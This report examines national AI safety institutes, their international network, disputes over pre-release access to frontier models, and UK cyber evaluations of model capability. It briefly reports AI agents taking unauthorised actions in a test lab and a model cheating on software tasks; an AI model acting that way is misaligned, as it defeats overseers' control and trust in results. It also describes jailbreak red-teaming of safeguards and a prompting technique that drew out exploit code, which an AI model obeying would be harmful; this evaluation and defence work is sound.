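# National AI safety institutes: can they work across borders and keep pace with AI?

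## What AI safety institutes are and how their network formed

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff test the most capable AI models, study how to test them better, and advise ministers on what they find. The UK opened the first one in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. About a dozen governments now have something similar. Nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network (the Network) that tries to align their test methods. Most of the institutes have no power to give companies orders. The exception is the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers over developers.

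### What an institute does

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave its new body three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Early evaluations were to cover how models might help people who want to do harm, for instance with cyber-attacks or chemical and biological weapons. They were also to cover effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, meaning models that deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to attempts to stop them.

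Companies already ran such tests on their own models. The UK government argued for a public body on the grounds that nobody outside the companies could verify the results and that the companies had no common standard of quality. It added that some tests draw on very sensitive national security knowledge, which only governments hold.

Suppose a company is about to release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and an institute wants to know whether the model could help someone break into an office network. The institute's staff build a small simulated network with a few weaknesses, tell the model to fetch a file from the finance server, and count how often it succeeds over many attempts. This kind of test is called an evaluation. If the staff run it before the public release, it is called pre-deployment testing, and the company still has time to make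 changes.

If the model fails, the result may reveal little about its ability, because the staff gave it only a chat window. With a command line, some standard hacking tools, better instructions and more time, the same model might reach the file half the time. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and an institute that does it badly will report a model as weaker than it is. From the start, the UK government's list of research topics included the gap that opens when evaluators underestimate a system.

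The staff then test the version that the public will use. It has safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the model from helping with dangerous requests, such as training it to refuse and filtering out certain answers. The staff pose as attackers and try to get around these safeguards. The capability test and the safeguard test measure different things, and the worrying result is a model that can carry out the break-in and that a determined stranger can persuade to do so.

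Others mostly decide what happens after an institute tests a system. The UK government wrote that its institute is not a regulator, will not label any system "safe" and takes no responsibility for decisions to release. It hoped the institute's work would lead to better-informed decisions and give early warning of the worst risks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a comparison with the US road safety agency, which runs cars into walls, shares the data with the public, and then sets national standards. An AI safety institute typically does the equivalent of the crash test, publishes some of the data, and leaves binding standards to others, if anyone sets them.

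### From Bletchley to the Network

The institutes came out of a summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The declaration defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the models the institutes set out to test would change as AI advanced.

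A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China was not in the group. The later Network resembles this group much more than the full summit. Nine of the eleven governments in the testing session became members, while Germany and Italy have no seats of their own. The tenth member, Kenya, had joined the declaration but not the testing session.

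The UK launched its institute that same day. It grew out of a team that the government had spent four months building. The team was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised tests before and after release and said that developers should not be "marking their own homework". The government had already agreed partnerships with Singapore and the new US AI Safety Institute. The US institute followed an executive order by President Biden and was housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the UK and US institutes would work "in lockstep".

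The next step came at a second summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 governments there released a statement of intent on international cooperation in AI safety science, and the Australian government describes the Network's work as building on it. The members held their first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They are:

- Australia, Canada, France, Japan and Kenya
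- the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States
- the European Union

The members met again in Vancouver in 2025, and in San Diego that December. At the San Diego meeting they adopted a new name and the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 they met in Seoul, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first document of shared best practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists making evaluations easier to compare as one of its purposes, and says that members will turn next to models that act as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools.

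### Why the names changed

Readers who follow the subject through older documents will meet several names for the same bodies.

| Body | Name | Since |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute (UK AISI) | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 |
| | AI Security Institute | February 2025 |
| US centre | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 |
| | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 |
| | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 |
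| The Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | November 2024 |
| | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, presented the change from "safety" to "security" as a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The AI Security Institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That removed some of the topics the founding paper had listed under effects on society, but the institute has continued to study how well models persuade people. It remains part of the UK's science and technology department and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks.

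The first American change was more confrontational. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The renamed centre kept its testing work and gained the task of representing the United States against foreign rules that it considers burdensome.

The second change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to better capture the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. As Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order defines super intelligence as whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence. So the name CAISSI does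 not mean that the centre deals only with future, superhuman systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same work as before: voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign models.

The Network took longer to agree on a new name. Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, interviewed the head of the South Korean institute after the 2025 meeting in Canada, where some members had opposed a new name proposed after the British and American institutes changed theirs. The members agreed to keep working together even though their national approaches were diverging. The Network adopted the new name five months later. The UK government attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the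 pace of AI development. The AI Security Institute, in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, added that countries need shared ways to understand AI systems if people are to trust and adopt them.

"Safety" no longer appears in any of the three names, though the Singaporean and Canadian institutes still use it. The change may mean less than it seems to. Measurement is also a subject on which governments with very different views of regulation can cooperate, since agreeing on how to run a test doesn't commit them to a law. This may be why the network still has ten members, though the official statements do not say so.

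### Scale and pace

This arrangement raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether many countries can produce results that others trust and use (scale), and whether results arrive while they still describe the best models (pace). Both go back to the UK's founding paper, which sets out a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" (pace) and promises to share findings with other countries where the models will be in use (scale).

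To illustrate scale, suppose UK AISI finds that a new model can carry out the whole break-in on the simulated office network. The arrangement works across borders if Canadian officials can see what the British staff tested and how, and can act on the finding without repeating the work. The Canadian institute would also need to get nearly the same answer from the same model and test, or be able to explain the difference. This has to hold for more than two or three members. If only the British and American institutes produce results and the other eight read them, the Network is useful but has not scaled.

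Institutes that cooperate successfully can first share methods, then produce comparable results, and finally rely on one another's results. In the formal version of this reliance, called mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results as if they were its own. The San Diego and Seoul announcements cover shared methods and comparable results, but neither commits any member to accept another's findings.

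Trust between members also depends on how much each is willing to disclose. In a piece that accompanied the Seoul meeting, the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive material such as weapons-related and cyber test data. The exception is sensible, but it covers some of the tests that governments most need to compare. The American position is less clear. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Later that month the centre released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much a model adds to what people can do without it. The centre therefore still publishes methods, but partners who want to rely on American findings also need to see those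 findings, publicly or privately.

CAISI's mandate also raises a question of motive, because it includes working for "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". NIST (2026) wrote that the preliminary consensus from the San Diego talks reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. This gives other members a reason to want to check the methods. The methods may still be good, since someone has to write the first draft and CAISI had relevant experience.

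To keep pace with AI, an institute has to get its findings to decision-makers ideally before a model's release, and at the latest while the model is still among the strongest in use. Its tests also have to be hard enough to tell strong models apart. An institute could deliver a result within days and still fail this second requirement if every recent model breaks into the simulated office on nearly every attempt. It could also build an excellent test but report the results after the developer has replaced the model. The UK's mission suggests a stricter standard, that an institute should already have seen a dangerous new ability in a test by the time it appears in the world.

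Working across borders can conflict with keeping pace with AI. One institute can rewrite a test as soon as a new model makes it too easy, but if it does so alone, its new results can no longer be compared with other institutes' results. To keep their results comparable, ten members have to agree on the change first, and agreement is slow. Twenty months passed between the Network's first meeting and its first best-practice document.

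## How institutes get access to models and what they can do with a finding

Until a model is on the market, an institute can test it only if the developer provides access. Governments get this early access in three ways. The UK and the United States ask developers for access, and developers agree. Since June 2026, a US presidential order has also invited developers to submit their strongest models up to 30 days early. The EU can legally demand access and fine developers that refuse.

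### Voluntary agreements

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only new legislation could change this. The American centre also started without this power. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, and many of the other leading developers followed in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

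Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives an unusually detailed list of what such access can include. The company promised the US government early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working beside the government's testers. It also promised computing power for government tests, prompt notice of serious misuse, and advance copies of its reports on attackers. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to force its engineers to help testers get the most out of it. Still, Anthropic made these promises on the day the government lifted an order that had taken its best models off the market, so the promises may not show what developers would offer without such pressure.

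Testing under these agreements can be extensive. Anthropic offers its strongest model in two versions: Fable, which has strong safeguards and is open to the public, and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and goes only to approved organisations, mainly for defending computer systems. In the weeks before the release of Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They were looking for jailbreaks, or ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

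The developer decides which models to share, with whom and how early, and it can stop sharing at any time. Anthropic's promise to the US government covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and the company would presumably decide which models qualify.

### The US executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets out the following process:

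1. Government agencies build a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyber-attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
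4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The order also states that nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The government sees the model first, then the trusted partners, then everyone else. A foreign institute can at best be one of the trusted partners. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, which is much narrower than what UK AISI tests for. The agencies must consult the director of NIST, but, as Axios noted at the time, the order gives no role to CAISI, the centre at NIST. This is awkward for the Network because CAISI is its American member, while an intelligence agency decides which models matter most, using secret criteria.

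The White House finalised the framework in August but has not published it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps to itself, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the final release, which makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to fix problems. Axios also reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

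The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and judge who meets it, with no outsider able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, assess the models and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Published criteria would help foreign institutes most, because they currently cannot tell what they would need to do to qualify.

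The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more positive. It argues that a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities is just what a mandatory system would need, even though the order rules out such a system.

### The EU's legal powers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will exceed that threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, and a code of practice describes how they can do this.

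The AI Office is part of the Commission, which has four main powers over these developers.

| Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Demand information (Article 91) | Require technical documents and anything else it needs to check that a developer complies |
| Test (Article 92) | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can require access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code |
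| Require action (Article 93) | Tell a developer to meet its duties, to reduce a serious risk that a test has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act calls the first three "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks the fine. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

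The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later. All four powers now apply, but developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply.

On paper, no other member of the Network can do as much. But the Act has no approval step before release, and it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The AI Office may hear about a model while it is still in training, but it cannot count on a legal right to test that model before the public gets it. The Act's duties also apply only if the model reaches the EU market. If an American company offers a model only to American organisations, the Commission has little authority over it.

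In September 2026, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks and about three months after the model's release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1. The agency does not hold the AI Office's powers, so this case is not a test of them, but it suggests that European bodies still get some of their access by negotiation.

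### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, but in public the government was calmer. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. At that point, Anthropic's decision could still have been an isolated case.

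On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy, had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the request the next day. Anthropic appeared to have complied, and had said when it launched Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the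 US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, so developers could again give the British early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, described the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. The dispute had been public for 17 days. By then the British government was preparing to call for international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

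The American reason has some merit. If a new model is very good at finding security holes, it makes sense for a government to look for holes in its own systems before more people get the model, and every extra tester is another place from which access could leak. This supports the US going first, but that only works for the British if they still have time to test before release. UK AISI got GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same month, so the American policy did not always shut the British out. If the US review takes the full 30 days and starts with a nearly finished model, though, British testers may get the model on the day of its release or not at all. They can still test a public model such as Opus 5.5 after release, but they have to keep waiting for a restricted one such as Mythos 5.1.

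Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by The Next Web, said UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, the order of testing may matter more than it would if the American centre were the stronger tester. Brundage called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", and Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more such withholding. McBride argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious".

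McBride's timing may prove too pessimistic, given how fast the White House changed its mind. But the dispute showed that good relations with developers aren't enough to secure UK AISI's access. That access depended on companies that needed the goodwill of the US government, which could end it with an informal request, and no British law prevented this. If this can happen to UK AISI, which Bloomberg describes as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, smaller institutes in the Network have even less reason to count on early access. They may depend on what the British and Americans choose to share.

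### What follows from a finding

When testers find a weakness in a model's safeguards before release, the simplest outcome is that the developer fixes it. The testers describe the attack, the developer changes the model or its filters, and the testers try again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. This work mostly happens in private, so outsiders can seldom tell how serious a problem was or whether the fix worked. It also depends on the developer agreeing that there is a problem.

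A finding can also lead to a public warning. In April 2026 UK AISI tested an early version of Mythos and found that it could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. The institute then advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access, configure systems properly and keep full logs, and referred them to the national cyber agency. The June executive order aims at something similar in the United States, with a clearing house through which agencies and companies find software flaws, check them and coordinate the repairs. Other countries can easily use such warnings. A hospital in Kenya can install an update without having tested the model, and nobody has to accept another country's test as official.

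A finding can also delay or narrow a release. OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June 2026. It showed the US government the model's capabilities beforehand and, at the government's request, began with a small group of trusted partners. The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Later that month, the White House was reportedly deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes. The administration called participation voluntary, but the report's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

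Delays give defenders time to prepare. Their drawbacks are harder to judge, because the government has not explained what it found in GPT-5.6 or what changed during those 12 days.

### The export controls of June 2026

The most drastic response so far began with a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After hearing about the report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June, three days after the release, to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

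Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted. In its tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but it was right to compare the model with others, because a jailbreak adds little to the danger if older models can already do what it gets a new model to do.

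Even so, Anthropic worked with the government on a fix. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors the conversation and blocks suspicious requests, and reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong. The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a fragile truce.

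The order's legal basis was shaky. The Commerce Department used a type of letter that tells a single company it needs a licence to export something. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the order fits the export rules badly. The department relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it applied the order to nearly all foreigners. It also had to assume that answering a prompt counts as releasing the technology, although the user never sees the model's parameters or code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. The essay counters that the same rules exempt finished software from this kind of control, even though a determined engineer can partly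 work out the original code from it. Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in court on 23 June.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary, since it did not rest on a formal test or an agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. That seems to be the main lesson for institutes. The US government and UK AISI had both helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but nobody had settled in advance which kind of failure would justify pulling the model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points:

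- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it opens up
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first. Companies are drafting the scale together, so they will probably use it, but governments would still have to decide what score triggers what response.

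The case also shows that one government's decision can cut off users in other countries. Users in Britain, Japan and Canada lost access to the model on the same evening as users in the United States, and those three governments had no say in the decision.

### Should access be voluntary?

Supporters of voluntary access stress its speed. The James Madison Institute endorses a proposal for developers to give the American centre access to models with new kinds of capability a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. A voluntary agreement can also change as fast as the models do, while a statute that names particular tests may be out of date before it takes effect. Supporters also argue that voluntary access encourages candour. A developer that trusts the testers can tell them where it suspects problems and have the staff who know the model best help them. If every disclosure might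 lead to a fine, the developer's lawyers will want to review its answers before the testers see them.

An institute that relies on developers' goodwill can lose its access at any time, so it has a reason to soften its findings. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, told his followers that an institute in this position "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent tests mandatory. In August UK AISI reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in its laboratory, and weeks later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. There is no evidence that the two events are connected, and the White House's policy is a more likely explanation.

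The main worry about compulsion is that governments will abuse it. The James Madison Institute predicts that any regulatory choke point, however well meant, will become a political tool for later administrations. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics, similarly fears that a White House could give one party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. But it proposes a different remedy, a law that would let the government restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and a right for Congress to overrule the decision.

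Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress piece, returned to the subject in October in the legal publication Lawfare. His article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), argues that the United States already has licensing in practice. He concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing system. But the government used export controls to remove one company's models from the market, and two weeks later that company's main rival limited a launch at the government's request and waited for approval to go further. The government also decides which models count, using secret standards, and helps choose who gets them early. In his view, a company can decline to take part only if it will risk the treatment Anthropic received.

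Soon after the order appeared, Just Security, a law and policy publication, argued that courts would quickly stop any permit system that had no basis in statute. That may well be right about the law, but it doesn't fully answer Conner, whose argument is about how companies behave. Anthropic thought the June order was wrong and still complied the same day. A company with a model to sell may prefer a short delay to a long lawsuit against a government that is also its regulator and potential customer.

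Conner's description fits the strongest closed American models in the summer of 2026 well but the rest of the market poorly, because the framework reportedly leaves out open models and many companies with weaker systems. An ordinary licensing system would also have published criteria and a way to appeal. Anthropic objected to how the government acted in June, but it supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

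Legally requiring access would only partly help institutes outside the United States. The UK could copy the EU and make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would protect UK AISI if a developer changed its mind. It would do much less if the White House told developers to wait, because a company could obey both governments by launching later in Britain or not at all. The EU has more bargaining power because its market is larger, but it has the same problem with models that never go on sale there. Early access to American models therefore depends partly on the US government, whatever other countries' laws require. The October reversal restored British access but did not settle what the rule is, and Conner's Lawfare article lists as an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

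## How fast tests are overtaken by the models they measure

Early access to a model is of little use unless the institute has a test that the model might fail. Once the best models score close to 100% on a test, it no longer shows how much they differ or how much the newest one has improved, a problem evaluators call saturation. The best public record of saturation comes from UK AISI's cyber tests. In spring 2026, two new models became too capable for the institute's main set of cyber tasks to measure. Later that year, two more solved a much harder test the first time UK AISI tried it on them.

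### How UK AISI measures progress

A score of 70% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the questions were. UK AISI gets around this by measuring difficulty in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, sets out the method:

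1. The staff assemble a set of self-contained tasks, which they call the narrow cyber suite. In each one, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system.
2. They give every task a length. For over a third of the tasks, they timed human experts doing the work. For the rest, experts estimated how long it would take.
3. They run each model on the tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the chunks of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes.
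4. Models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer. From the results, the staff estimate the length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time.
5. They do this for the best models of each period and fit an exponential curve to the results. The curve gives the doubling time, which is the number of months in which the horizon doubles.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed four times out of five at tasks like those in the suite that take an expert 16 minutes. The model may need more or less time.

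The exponential curve has a simple form, where d is the doubling time in months:

horizon after t months = horizon today × 2^(t/d)

If the horizon starts at 16 minutes and doubles every 8 months, it reaches 45 minutes after one year and a little over two hours after two years. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it reaches about an hour and a half after one year and about nine hours after two years. Test designers therefore need to know which doubling time is closer to the truth when deciding how hard to make the next set of tests. UK AISI warns that the curve is an imperfect summary of past results and not a forecast.

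The token cap makes every model look weaker than it is. UK AISI accepts this because a fixed budget and a simple scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) make results from different years comparable. In its tests on simulated networks, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap, and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Because recent models gain the most from larger budgets, the cap understates their abilities the most, and the true doubling time may be shorter than the measured one.

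The amount of work a model can do with a fixed number of tokens can also vary. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that after staff improved the scaffold for a leading model, they could reach a 25% success rate on a set of cyber tasks with about 13% of the tokens needed before. A real attacker could make the same improvements and would have no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens. The time horizons are good for comparing models under equal conditions but a poor guide to what a determined user could achieve.

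### From eight months to the end of the scale

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months at success rates of both 50% and 80%. The Trends Report calls this figure an upper bound, so the institute already thought progress might be faster. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months. This estimate covered the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer.

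Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed far above either trend. The suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth on every attempt once staff removed the cap.

If a model always succeeds at the longest tasks, staff know that its time horizon is long but need longer tasks to find out where it starts to fail. According to The Decoder, the two models rise sharply above both trend lines on UK AISI's chart, with wide uncertainty around each. The suite can still measure the newest models only because of the cap. Without it, their success rates are so high that the institute cannot calculate time horizons.

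UK AISI said in May that it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It does not appear to have published a new doubling time since, perhaps because the suite can no longer support one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

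The 4.7-month doubling time is uncertain because the long tasks matter most to the estimate and there are only six of them. Another six could easily have turned out harder or easier for the models. The staff also have few human timings for these tasks, and other experts might have been faster or slower. If experts overestimated how long the longest tasks take, the recent models would seem more capable than they are, since only they complete such tasks, and the estimated doubling time would be too short.

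The curve also depends on a small number of models. When UK AISI left out one model at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that no single model affects the result heavily, but it doesn't show whether a different choice of tasks would change it.

Some outside support comes from METR, a research nonprofit that calculates time horizons for software engineering. UK AISI works out a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024, or 4 months if it includes Mythos Preview. The tasks are different, so a badly chosen set of cyber tasks can't explain the agreement. But METR uses a similar method on many of the same models, so the two estimates may share some errors. For example, if testers miss cheating, a model's horizon will look longer than it is. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software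 tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

Given these doubts, it is debatable whether the doubling time is four months or eight. UK AISI concludes more cautiously that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has been doubling in months rather than years.

### Three simulated networks

The tasks in the narrow suite mostly test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to combine many. UK AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack without human help. The Trends Report said the best models still struggled with this. It gave results for the first three of nine stages in one range, and success rates on the second and third were low, though the institute's 2026 results look very different.

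| Range | What it simulates | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network with a deliberately planted route | Mythos Preview, first version: 3 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10; Mythos Preview, newer version: 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Mythos Preview, newer version: 3 of 10; no earlier model solved it |
| Zero Energy | A company network with much stronger security and no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: all 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

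The Last Ones is the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview first completed in April. Human professionals need about 20 hours for it, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps shows models' progress before any of them finishes the attack. If UK AISI had counted only complete solutions, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that never got past the first step.

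UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It doubled the number of complete solutions on The Last Ones and became the first model to solve Cooling Tower, which Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes as an industrial control range. With only ten attempts, a model whose ability hadn't changed could easily score three one week and six the next. The improvement on both ranges makes chance a less likely explanation, and UK AISI treats the jump as real. If it is, a test result applies only to the version tested. A report written before release may understate the abilities of the model that the public gets, and institutes may need to test again after major updates.

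UK AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder. It took five months to design, build and secure, and it simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the American security company SpecterOps helped to build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design. According to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to see whether models could find a way in that nobody had put there.

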